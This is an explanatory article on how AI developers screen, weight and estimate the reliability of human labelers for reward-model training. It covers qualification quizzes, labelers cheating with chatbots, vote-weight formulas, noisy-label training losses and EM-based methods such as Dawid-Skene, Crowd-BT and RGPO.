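Researchers have also tested qualification exams on crowd workers. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) compared ways to improve the quality of labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Screening workers for relevant cognitive skills and training them produced significantly better labels than the control conditions. Because the approach combined screening with training, we can't tell from this result what a test would achieve alone.

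*Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) shows how a qualification test can select for the wrong thing. The researchers screened Mechanical Turk workers in two steps, then had those who passed evaluate summaries. These workers agreed strongly with each other, which would have made the screening look successful to a developer who checked only agreement, but their judgements matched those of experts less closely than the researchers had hoped.

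None of these studies pairs a domain quiz with comparisons of AI answers, so none tests whether quiz scores predict how reliably labelers judge those answers. Weighting by skill questions depends on that link, which developers could check with a small study. If 50 labelers each take a pharmacology quiz and then judge 20 gold comparisons about drugs, the developer has 1,000 judgements with known answers. Twenty judgements per person are too few to measure each labeler's reliability precisely, but the full set is probably enough to show whether reliability rises with quiz scores and by roughly how much. It would also be worth checking whether the quiz predicts anything that a labeler's job title doesn't.

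### How AI companies screen labelers

OpenAI's hiring process for InstructGPT labelers tested judgement more than knowledge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked AI answers, and that OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6.

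It is unclear how much the screening test helped. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without screening them, to check whether its results held for labelers who had not supplied training data. Those labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group. The screened labelers may still have been better judges, but the published numbers don't show it.

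A test of agreement with researchers and a pharmacology quiz also measure different things. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases from labelers who supply independent evidence about facts. Coyne argues that designers who write the "correct" labels themselves are treating labelers as extensions of their own judgement. If the designers know no pharmacology, a pharmacist who corrects them would lose marks on such a test. When labelers are meant to supply evidence on difficult matters, Coyne recommends prioritising expertise and perhaps excluding people who lack it.

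In September 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, told its data labelers to take tests that would sort them by subject and determine their future roles. Business Insider reported that workers had less than 24 hours to complete the tests. The subjects included science, finance, medicine and Grok's personality, and in one test workers had to rank posts on the social network X.

Almost immediately afterwards, xAI dismissed about 500 people, a third of its data annotation team, and cut most of its generalist roles, according to The Decoder. The company said on X that it would expand its specialist team tenfold, in fields such as science, medicine and finance. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that workers lost access to company systems as soon as they received notice.

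These accounts come largely from Business Insider's reporting on internal messages, and xAI did not respond to its request for comment. They are consistent with xAI wanting subject knowledge and using tests to find it, but they don't show that the tests worked, or even that the results decided who lost their jobs. The test on ranking posts probably measured taste rather than knowledge, because there is no answer key for which post is better.

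xAI has since recruited by occupation. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) found job postings for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to join the teams that train Grok. By June 2026 the company had hundreds of subject experts on its human data team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

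Vendors that supply labelers to AI companies also sort applicants by subject. Mercor screens many of its experts with an AI interviewer. DataAnnotation gives applicants an online assessment, with separate ones for subjects such as coding and chemistry.

All of these practices determine who gets which work. That amounts to giving each labeler a weight of one or zero in each domain, rather than the graded weights that Metz and colleagues' proposal suggests. This is simpler, but it ignores differences in score among those who passed. A pharmacist who scored 20 out of 20 has the same influence on the reward model as one who passed with 13.

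### Cheating with chatbots

A labeler who takes a test at home can ask a chatbot for the answers. When Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023, their best GPT-4 result was 39%, so a chatbot would have been little help on questions that hard. Less than a year later, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 had outscored human experts with doctorates on a subset of the same questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a textbook pharmacology quiz is much easier than GPQA.

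Suppose the lay user gives all 20 questions to a chatbot that gets 18 right. His corrected score is now 0.87 and his ability about +1.9, which puts him above the pharmacist. If he then judges queries on his own, the developer will give the most weight to someone who falls for answer B most of the time. Shrinkage won't help much, because he would get the same score on a second quiz.

If he also uses the chatbot for the comparisons, his score does predict his reliability, since the same system is answering in both cases. But the developer is then paying a person for a chatbot's answers, which it could have bought directly. Worse, many labelers may use the same chatbot and repeat its mistakes. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation even though it all came from one source.

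Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarisation task. The study was small. Chatbots save a lot of effort on writing tasks, so the rate could be lower when workers only have to click on one of two answers. It could easily be higher on a test that decides whether someone gets hired.

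Attention checks no longer catch answers generated by AI. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that filled in surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. These checks are designed to catch people who skip part of the text, and a chatbot processes all of it.

Simple deterrents help somewhat. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one and also disabling copy and paste roughly halved that share. But disabling copy and paste does little to stop someone who photographs the screen with a phone, and a tight time limit penalises careful readers as well as cheats.

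Supervision is more effective but costs more. A developer could test labelers at an exam centre or in a live video interview, where a pharmacologist asks follow-up questions. It could do this only for people who claim expertise, because a lay user with a low score has nothing to gain from cheating. It could also retest a random few under supervision. A drop from 18 at home to 8 in the interview would suggest that the labeler cheated, and the possibility of a retest may discourage others from cheating.

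Writing questions that chatbots get wrong is less promising. Such questions exist, but each new model answers more of them correctly, and they tend to be obscure. A practising pharmacist might fail them too, and then the quiz would no longer measure the knowledge that matters for drug queries.

Developers can also keep checking after the test by mixing gold comparisons into the ordinary work. These will expose a labeler who used a chatbot on the test, unless he also uses it on the gold comparisons. In that case, developers will need other evidence, such as how long he spends on each query or whether his mistakes match those of a particular model. Some companies may prefer to allow AI assistance. They would then need to test labelers with the same tools they will use on the job, and look for people who can tell when the chatbot is wrong.

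## Turning skill and difficulty into a weight

Giving labelers graded weights, instead of treating everyone who passes a test alike, requires a number for how much better one labeler is than another. Metz and colleagues give no formula for what they call "the expected quality of reward". The most useful definition is predicted reliability, the probability that a particular labeler picks the better answer on a particular query. It depends on the labeler's skill, θ, which the quiz estimates, and on the query's difficulty, d.

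### A formula for reliability

One simple formula is

p = 0.5 + 0.5 · σ(θ − d).

This formula is an illustration, and real labelers may not follow it. It has the same form as the quiz formula, but with a higher guessing rate of one half because a comparison has only two options. Here σ(θ − d) is the chance that the labeler knows the deciding fact and spots the error. Otherwise, she picks at random and is right half the time.

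The difficulty d has to be on the same scale as θ. It includes the difficulty of spotting the error, so it isn't the same as the difficulty of a quiz question about the same fact.

The floor of one half is the formula's main weakness. If d is about −0.8, the formula matches the pharmacist's 95% accuracy on the simvastatin query, but it predicts 68% accuracy for lay users, who are actually right 30% of the time. Developers could lower the floor for queries with a tempting wrong answer, but they would first have to know which queries those are.

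### How many lay users equal one expert?

Suppose several labelers judge the same query, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. If A is better, a labeler with reliability p picks A with probability p. If B is better, she picks A with probability 1 − p. Her vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If labelers make their errors independently, the factors from all their votes multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

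w = log(p / (1 − p)).

With the reliability formula above, p/(1 − p) simplifies to 1 + 2e^(θ − d). The pharmacist's ability was +1.4 and the lay user's −1.4, which gives these weights:

| | θ − d | σ(θ − d) | Reliability p | Vote weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, hard query (d = 1) | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.799 | 1.38 |
| Lay user, hard query (d = 1) | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.542 | 0.167 |
| Pharmacist, easy query (d = −3) | 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 5.10 |
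| Lay user, easy query (d = −3) | 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.916 | 2.39 |

On the hard query, the ratio of the pharmacist's weight to a lay user's is 1.38 / 0.167, or about 8.3, so she outweighs up to eight lay users who all disagree with her. On the easy query, the ratio is 5.10 / 2.39, or about 2.1, so she outweighs only two. Metz and colleagues propose this pattern, and it needs no separate rule about when experts count more. As queries get harder still, the ratio climbs towards e^2.8, or about 16, while both weights shrink towards zero.

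If eight lay users vote against the pharmacist on the hard query, their weights add up to 1.33. Her weight is only 0.05 higher, which means a 51% chance that she is right, so the vote doesn't settle the question.

The difficulty estimate can greatly affect the result. Suppose the pharmacist and nine lay users vote on the simvastatin query, where their true reliabilities are 95% and 30%. If every vote counts equally and a coin toss settles ties, the correct answer wins about 18% of the time. Using the weights for a hard query raises that to 91%, because the lay users can then overrule the pharmacist only if all nine oppose her. Using the weights for an easy query raises it to only 26%.

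The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors in estimating the lay users' reliability. The pharmacist outweighs only three of them if they are right 60% of the time on the hard query instead of 54%, but 34 of them if they are right 51% of the time. The calculation also assumes that labelers make mistakes independently, so it gives too much weight to eight lay users who share a misconception.

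### Other ways to combine skill and difficulty

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, multiplied expertise and difficulty instead of subtracting one from the other. In their model,

log(p / (1 − p)) = expertise × ease,

where ease is the inverse of difficulty and is always positive. A labeler with no expertise guesses, and so does everyone on an infinitely difficult item. Expertise can also be negative, which describes someone who can tell the two options apart but consistently picks the wrong one.

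*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that difficulty in this model changes only how steeply reliability rises with skill. In standard test theory, as in the formula above, difficulty shifts the whole curve, so a person needs more skill to be equally reliable on a harder item.

The left side of Whitehill and colleagues' equation is the vote weight. When two people judge the same query, the query's ease multiplies both of their weights and cancels from the ratio. A pharmacist who outweighs eight lay users on a drug query would therefore also outweigh eight of them on a cover letter. On hard queries, the product model reduces everyone's weight by the same factor, so experts don't gain a larger advantage.

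Difficulty still helps that model estimate expertise, since a mistake on an easy item is stronger evidence of low skill. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labelers judging 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good labelers were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%, while everyone was right on the easy ones. A majority vote got 11.2% of all images wrong. An older method that estimates skill but not difficulty got 8.4% wrong, and their model, which estimates both, got 4.5% wrong. They report 25 good labelers for every bad one, but a majority of that mix would almost never be wrong, so there were presumably 25 bad labelers for every good one. In that case, someone who knew the labelers' true reliabilities could have cut the error to about 1.5%, so a good test of skill could lower the error further.

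They also tested the method with twenty Mechanical Turk workers, who judged whether smiles in 160 photographs showed genuine enjoyment. Two certified experts supplied the correct labels. The model's labels matched the experts' on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote.

*An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar, 2018) uses the same model and concludes that estimating expertise well matters more than estimating difficulty. We would expect this when difficulty cancels from the vote. The conclusion doesn't follow for a model in which the expert's advantage depends on the query, as the drop from 91% to 26% shows.

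Their experiment also suggests that skill estimates can help assign tasks to labelers. They simulated 24 labelers and 750 tasks, and repeatedly sent the most uncertain task to the labeler who seemed most skilled. This reached almost perfect accuracy with about 3,300 labels, while going through the tasks in order with randomly chosen labelers took about 5,500.

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, let expertise vary with the item instead of giving each person a single skill number. They found that expertise did vary in real tasks, and that their method had clear advantages over methods that considered only a labeler's general characteristics. Separate quizzes for each domain are a simple version of this idea. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, use a more general form in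 which a person's answer depends on who they are, what the query is and when they see it. Including time would allow for changes such as a pharmacist getting tired.

Developers can use the quiz score as one input to a skill estimate, rather than as the estimate itself. *Crowd Labeling* (2013) describes an extension of Whitehill and colleagues' model that predicts expertise from known facts about a labeler, such as education, and learns from the data how much each fact matters. A quiz score could be one of those facts, and the model could give it almost no influence if it didn't predict expertise. However, developers need the same information about every labeler.

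### From a vote to a training loss

Vote weights require several comparisons of the same query, but reward model data often has only one. In that case, the developer has to put reliability into the training loss, and there are three main ways to do so. Below, Δ is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one.

| Method | Loss for one comparison |
|---|---|
| Loss weighting | −w · log σ(Δ) |
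| Rescaled likelihood | −log σ(β · Δ) |
| Label-flip mixture | −log[(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)] |

Suppose the true reward gap between two kinds of answer is 2. Half of the comparisons come from pharmacists with β = 1, who pick the better answer 88% of the time. The other half come from lay users with β = 0.2, who pick it 60% of the time. If the developer pools all the comparisons, the better answer gets 74% of the votes. The standard loss then trains the reward model toward a gap equal to the log-odds of that share, 1.04, which is about half the true gap.

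**Loss weighting** counts each pharmacist's comparison several times. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the better answer gets 81% of the weighted vote and the gap rises to 1.45. At 10 to 1, the gap is 1.78. It reaches 2 only if the developer ignores the lay users, because the loss still treats every choice as if someone with β = 1 had made it. The vote weights from the previous calculation, which have a ratio of 5 to 1 in this example, also fall short, with a gap of 1.61. Vote weights are the right way to decide which answer is better, but a reward model also has to learn the size of the gap.

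**Rescaled likelihood** puts β inside the formula instead. With a gap of 2, it predicts that lay users will be right 60% of the time, which matches their actual accuracy. Their comparisons therefore don't pull the estimated gap down, and training recovers the true value of 2 if the β values are right. Each lay user's comparison carries about one eleventh as much information about the gap as a pharmacist's. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan also adjust the Bradley-Terry model itself.

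The developer has to calculate β from the quiz results. Under the rescaled likelihood, the vote weight, log(p/(1 − p)), equals β times the true gap. If the typical gap on hard queries is 2, the vote weights of 1.38 and 0.167 become β values of about 0.69 and 0.08. The developer has to guess the typical gap until they have a reward model.

**A label-flip mixture** assumes that the labeler forms the same preference as everyone else, but that her choice is reversed with probability ε. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a random answer, which means ε = 0.05 for everybody, since half of all random answers are right anyway. The reliability formula fits this method well. If people who see the error always choose the better answer, ε is 1 − p, or 0.20 for the pharmacist on the hard query and 0.46 for the lay user.

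The mixture and the rescaled likelihood differ most when one answer is much better than the other. A lay user with β = 0.2 and a lay user with ε = 0.37 are both right 60% of the time when the gap is 2. If the gap grows to 6, the first is right 77% of the time and the second 63%. The mixture is usually more realistic for missing knowledge. An answer that could damage a patient's muscles may be far worse than the alternative, but that doesn't make the mistake easier for a lay user to see. The rescaled likelihood suits carelessness better, because even a tired labeler is likely to notice a glaring difference.

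The mixture also handles surprising labels differently from the standard loss. If the reward model scores answer A 2 points above B and someone chooses B, the gradient on the score difference has a magnitude of 0.88 under the standard loss. With ε = 0.37, it falls to 0.07, because a flipped label now explains the choice much better than a wrong reward does. Above ε = 0.5, the gradient changes sign, and a vote for B raises the score of A.

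*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this mixture with DPO. It predicts ε separately for each pair from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable the text is to the model, and the model's own reward scores. In one test, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, and trained a small language model on the result. The model ranked 71% of unflipped test pairs correctly with their method, compared with 52% with ordinary DPO. Without added flips, the figures were 73% and 68%, but judges liked the two models' answers about equally often.

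That is encouraging evidence for the loss, but not for its use with human labelers, because the researchers generated the flips with a formula based on features of the text, which created a regular pattern to find. They also prove that their estimate of the flip probabilities converges quickly, but the proof assumes the reward is already accurate, which in turn requires accurate flip probabilities. A skill test could help because it provides information about ε that doesn't come from the reward model.

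The closest experiment with real people is on classification. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated skill and difficulty from crowd labels, rather than from a test, on six datasets that included animal photographs and film reviews. They trained classifiers with a loss that allows for the labeling errors those estimates predict, much as the mixture does. The simplest version was more accurate than training on the majority's labels, but its probabilities were less reliable, and other methods designed for crowd labels did better.

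### Why uneven shrinkage matters

The better answer still scores higher when the learned gap is 1.04 instead of 2. The smaller gap would be harmless if every gap shrank by the same factor, because the developer could weaken the penalty in the third training step by that factor and get the same AI model.

But gaps shrink more when labelers know less about the topic. Suppose correctness is worth 2 on medical queries and a tidy layout is worth 1.5. Everyone can judge layout, so the reward model learns its full value from pairs that differ only in layout. From pairs that differ only in correctness, it learns a value of just 1.04 for correctness. Now compare a correct but untidy answer with a wrong but tidy one. The correct answer should win by 0.5, but it loses by 0.46. Loss weighting at 3 to 1 raises the learned value of correctness only to 1.45, which is still slightly less than the 1.5 for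 layout.

The same thing happens between domains. If lay users judge cover letters as well as anyone, a gap of 2 on cover letters stays 2, while a gap of 2 on drug queries shrinks to 1. The third training step will then optimize more strongly for cover letters than for drug safety. A developer who checks only whether the reward model ranks pairs correctly within each domain will not notice this.

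### When β is wrong

Rescaling can undo this shrinkage, but only if the β values are accurate. The table shows what happens in the earlier example when the developer gets them wrong. The true values are 1 for pharmacists and 0.2 for lay users, and the true gap is 2.

| Assumed β, pharmacists | Assumed β, lay users | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
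| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 |

Underrating the lay users does little harm here, because the pharmacists' comparisons then largely determine the gap. Overrating the lay users is worse. Underrating the pharmacists is much worse, because the model can then fit their consistent choices only by making the gap very large. Shrinking a quiz score too much could have this effect in a domain with a short test, and inflate rewards there relative to other domains.

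The last row shows what might happen if lay users got high quiz scores with a chatbot's help and then judged the queries without it, while the pharmacists scored low by bad luck. Reversing the two β values gives a smaller gap than not adjusting.

Loss weighting is safer in one respect, because wrong weights can't make the learned gap overshoot. In this example, the gap stays between 0.4, which the lay users alone would give, and the pharmacists' 2, however wrong the weights are. A developer with only a rough test might reasonably start with loss weighting and accept some shrinkage in the gap.

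### The scale problem

Developers could skip the quiz and learn β together with the rewards. Comparisons determine only the ratios between labelers' β values, because multiplying every β by some factor and dividing the rewards by the same factor would fit the data equally well. Developers can fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average β to 1.

A convention is enough when the same people judge everything, but it fails when pharmacists judge only drugs and lawyers judge only contracts. If the developer sets the average β to 1 in each group, any real difference in reliability between the groups becomes a difference in reward. Answers in a domain with careful labelers will then seem to differ more in quality than answers in a domain with careless ones, even if the actual differences are equal.

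The signs can be ambiguous too, because reversing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the predicted choices the same. The data would fit equally well whether everyone usually picks the better answer or everyone usually picks the worse one. Wullschleger and colleagues found the same symmetry in some of their models and dealt with it by choosing sensible starting values. Whitehill and colleagues suggest assuming in advance that few people are consistently wrong, and fixing the labels of any items whose answer is known.

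A test could supply the missing anchor. The developer could set β to 1 for a labeler with θ = 1.4 in every domain, and estimate everyone else's β relative to that. A reward gap of 1 would then mean that a labeler of this standard picks the better answer 73% of the time. The developer would also assume that high scorers have a positive β, which settles the direction of the reward scale.

This works only if a θ of 1.4 means the same thing in every domain. It won't if the pharmacology quiz was easy or if most of the people who took the law quiz were lawyers. To put two subjects on one scale, someone has to judge what counts as comparable skill, such as the level of a newly qualified professional in each. Gold comparisons can partly check that judgement, but they measure β times the gap, so labelers will look better than they are in a domain with obvious errors.

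The label-flip mixture doesn't avoid the problem entirely. If labelers pick the better answer 60% of the time, the gap could be 2 with ε = 0.37, or 0.4 with no flips. Data on many pairs with different gaps can separate these cases in principle, because flips put a ceiling on how often people agree. In practice this is hard. Wullschleger and colleagues found that the guessing rate, a similar limit in their models, was the hardest quantity to recover.

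### Where difficulty estimates come from

A quiz measures labelers' skill, so the developer has to get the difficulty, d, from another source. The developer can estimate it from the comparisons, as Whitehill and colleagues do. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) notes that someone with only crowd labels, unlike an examiner who knows the right answers, has to estimate the correct labels, the skills and the difficulties together.

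Wullschleger and colleagues tested this by comparing skill and difficulty estimates made with and without the correct labels. Skill estimates agreed closely on five of the six datasets. Difficulty estimates agreed less closely and less consistently. Each dataset averaged at least three labels per item, and most averaged four or more. If a query is compared only once, there is no disagreement from which to estimate its difficulty.

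Disagreement among labelers is a poor measure of difficulty when many of them share a misconception. A model fitted only to the lay users' votes on the simvastatin query may estimate that B is correct and the query is fairly easy. It would then give the pharmacist less extra weight on a query where her vote should count most.

A better approach is to ask experts how much knowledge each type of query demands, then check those ratings against gold comparisons. Suppose labelers with θ = 1.4 are right on 80% of the gold comparisons about drug interactions. Their odds of being right are 4, and solving 1 + 2e^(1.4 − d) = 4 gives a difficulty of about 1. With 100 judgements, the standard error on that 80% is 4 percentage points, which puts the difficulty between about 0.6 and 1.3. That is precise enough to distinguish drug interactions from cover letters, but not to distinguish one drug query from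 another.

The developer could train a model to predict each query's difficulty from its text. Wullschleger and colleagues similarly adjust each item's difficulty using the classifier's internal representation of it. Xu and colleagues' features take little compute, but they are better at detecting answers that are tiring to compare or closely matched than answers that require specialist knowledge to judge. Expert labels of what a person needs to know would probably be a better training target.

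### Checking the predictions

Before using predicted reliabilities in training, the developer should compare them with labelers' actual accuracy on gold comparisons. The simplest way is to group judgements with similar predictions. Suppose the formula predicted 80% accuracy for a group of 400 judgements, and labelers were right on 272 (68%). The difference is six standard errors, so the prediction is too optimistic.

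Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across such groups. It can be zero even when the predictions are useless. Suppose half of the judgements come from pharmacists, who are right 80% of the time, and half from lay users, who are right 54% of the time. Predicting 67% for everyone is perfectly calibrated overall, but gives no reason to weight pharmacists differently from lay users.

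The Brier score detects this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an incorrect one. A lower score is better. Predicting 67% for everyone scores 0.221, while predicting 80% and 54% for the right people scores 0.204. The gap is small because individual choices are noisy even when the predictions are perfect, so the developer needs many gold comparisons to detect it.

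Lay users need the most judgements, because their vote weight changes quickly when their accuracy is near 50%. It takes more than 600 judgements to put a true accuracy of 54% two standard errors above guessing. The developer can pool people with similar quiz scores to reach that number, but should keep domains and difficulty levels separate. Otherwise, predictions that are too high on drugs and too low on cover letters could cancel out.

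If the predictions are off, the developer can refit the formula as

p = 0.5 + 0.5 · σ(a · (θ − d) + b),

choosing a and b to match the gold comparisons. A value of a near zero would mean that the quiz and the difficulty ratings together say almost nothing about who will be right. The developer should then test the refitted formula on different gold comparisons, for the same reason that Colson and Cooke held back some of their seed questions.

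No choice of a and b will help with a group that is right less than half the time. Reversing those labelers' votes, like using a negative β, would spoil their good judgements on easier queries. Unless the developer can isolate the queries that mislead them, it is safer to give their comparisons no weight on the harder queries and pay pharmacists for more comparisons.

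## Estimating reliability from the comparisons, without a test

Many researchers infer each labeler's reliability from the labels, without quizzes or gold comparisons, mainly by looking at which labelers agree with each other. This can work well when labelers make mistakes independently, but it can rank them in the wrong order when they share a misconception.

### What agreement can reveal

Suppose three labelers judge the same queries. Each has a fixed reliability p, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

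agreement between j and k = p_j · p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k).

Writing u = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right, simplifies this to

2 · agreement − 1 = u_j · u_k.

Suppose the pharmacist agrees with one lay user on 66% of queries and with another on 58%, while the two lay users agree with each other on 54%. The three products are then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the pharmacist's u, so her u is 0.8 and her reliability is 0.9. The lay users' reliabilities come out at 0.7 and 0.6, and none of these estimates required knowing the right answer to any query.

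We have to assume most labelers do better than guessing, because the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. We also need at least three labelers, because two give one equation with two unknowns.

### The expectation-maximisation loop

In real datasets, different people judge different queries, and few of them overlap neatly. The standard method for such data comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the labelers' error rates. Huang and colleagues apply it to comparisons of AI answers. The loop works like this:

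1. Start with a guess at the correct choice for every query. The majority's choice is a common one.
2. For each labeler, fill in a table called a confusion matrix. Its entry C(t, k) is the share of queries with correct choice t on which she chose k. This is the maximisation step.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how likely each choice is to be correct. For each possible choice t, multiply its overall frequency by C(t, k) for every labeler who judged the query, where k is what that labeler chose. Then divide by the total over all possible choices. This is the expectation step.
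4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. From the second round on, a query that is 80% likely to have choice A as correct counts as 0.8 of an A query and 0.2 of a B query.

For example, suppose the pharmacist, with a reliability of 0.9, picks A, and two lay users, each with a reliability of 0.6, pick B. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In the next maximisation step, this query adds 0.8 of a correct choice to the pharmacist's record and 0.2 to each lay user's.

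Huang and colleagues also let labelers declare a tie, so a confusion matrix can show that a labeler tends to avoid choosing between responses. Each round of the loop never makes the observed labels less probable. But the loop may stop at a local optimum, so the starting guess can affect the result.

### Adding a reward model to the loop

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels for each query. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method by Chen and colleagues, extends the idea to pairwise comparisons. It assumes that

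P(labeler j prefers A to B) = η_j · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_j) · σ(r(B) − r(A)).

This is the label-flip mixture with a separate flip rate, 1 − η_j, for each labeler. Because the rewards are shared, labelers can be checked against each other even if they never judged the same pair. If other people's comparisons imply that A is much better than C, preferring C to A somewhat lowers a labeler's estimated reliability.

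*RE-PO* uses the same formula to train language models. Its expectation step calculates the probability w that a recorded choice is correct:

w = P · η / (P · η + (1 − P)(1 − η)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to that choice. Suppose the model favours A by 2 points and a labeler picks B, so P is 0.12. If her reliability is 0.8, w is 0.35, and training treats her comparison as 35% of a vote for B and 65% of a vote for A. If her reliability is 0.95, w is 0.72. Her new reliability is the average w of all her comparisons, which the algorithm updates a little after each batch.

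Early in training, the model's predictions are close to 50%, so w is close to the labeler's assumed reliability. As the predictions become more confident, they overrule more labels. *RE-PO* proves that the loop finds the true reliabilities, but the proof assumes that the model's predictions already match people's true preferences. A model that has learned from lay users to favour long answers will give the pharmacist a lower reliability for choosing short ones.

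Other recent methods change the formula for a labeler's choice. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the rescaled likelihood, σ(β_j · gap), with β_j between −1 and 1. Its version of EM turns the main calculation into least-squares problems with exact solutions. On one large dataset, it finished in about 7 seconds, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same likelihood to simulated robots, with a neural network as the reward model. Gradient descent fits the reward model and a trust value for each expert together. The trust value plays the role of β, so training can follow an expert's choices, ignore them or reverse them.

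The method of Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, is for supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns the correct labels directly and there is no reward model. With K possible labels, they assume that

P(labeler j gives label y) = s_j · P(y) + (1 − s_j)/K.

Here P(y) is the model's prediction and s_j is the labeler's expertise. The labeler matches the model's prediction with weight s_j and otherwise guesses at random.

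Only some of the evidence for these methods comes from real people.

| Work | Real labelers | Simulated labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 227 people in MultiPref; HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its labelers | None |
| *RE-PO* | MultiPref | Controlled tests of whether it recovers known reliabilities |
| Shejole and colleagues | 4,091 people comparing ages in photographs; 624 comparing the difficulty of texts | Synthetic comparisons, and spammers added to the real data |
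| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Crowd workers and trained raters on four text-classification datasets | Usually three labelers at a time on five question-answering datasets |
| Hosseini and colleagues | None | All of them |

### How much it helps with real labelers

The benefit depends on how much the labelers differ in reliability. Ghiasvand and colleagues deliberately made the differences large by training only on labels from the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers. On a dataset of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, with one label per comment, their method was 92.4% accurate, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. When they used every available label, their method reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method followed by ordinary training, and 84.9% for a majority vote. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were all about equally good,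 their method made almost no difference.

The gains were smaller on ordinary comparison data. When Shejole and colleagues tested methods on pairs of faces ordered by age, the plain Bradley-Terry model was right on 79.0% of pairs and their method on 79.2%. But the people who collected this dataset had already used gold comparisons to remove spammers, which left less to correct. On the texts, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, and Crowd-BT did slightly better, at 70.0%. That dataset has only about 19 comparisons per person, which is very few for estimating anyone's reliability.

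Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of the workers. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately chose the wrong answer. Methods that estimate reliability held up much better than those that don't. These methods are therefore good at finding people who aren't trying, but that is a different task from finding a pharmacist among conscientious lay users.

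Huang and colleagues come closest to that task because they use MultiPref, in which both ordinary labelers and domain experts compare AI answers. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs the EM loop, drops queries that it classifies as ties, and gives more weight to queries on which reliable labelers agree. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without RGPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, RGPO raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 43.7% to 46.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, which has more everyday requests, the length-corrected win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. With a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Arena-Hard win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

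It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from knowing who is reliable. The EM loop classified 29% of MultiPref's queries as ties, compared with 12% when all labelers counted equally, so the new method trained on fewer contested pairs. Huang and colleagues found that removing labels people had marked as uncertain didn't do as well, but this was a much milder filter, removing only about 4% of the labels. A fairer comparison would drop as many contested queries without estimating reliability.

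Their results on HelpSteer2 raise the same doubt. That dataset has no labeler identities, so they treated the first label in each list as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. The method still improved most results. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences between labelers, but dropping contested queries could also explain much of the improvement.

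Under RGPO's default formula, the weights vary little, from 0.50 for a query on which reliable labelers are evenly split to 0.88 for one on which they all agree. Removing only the weights lowered the Arena-Hard score from 46.6% to 45.4%. Removing only the estimated labels lowered it to 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO.

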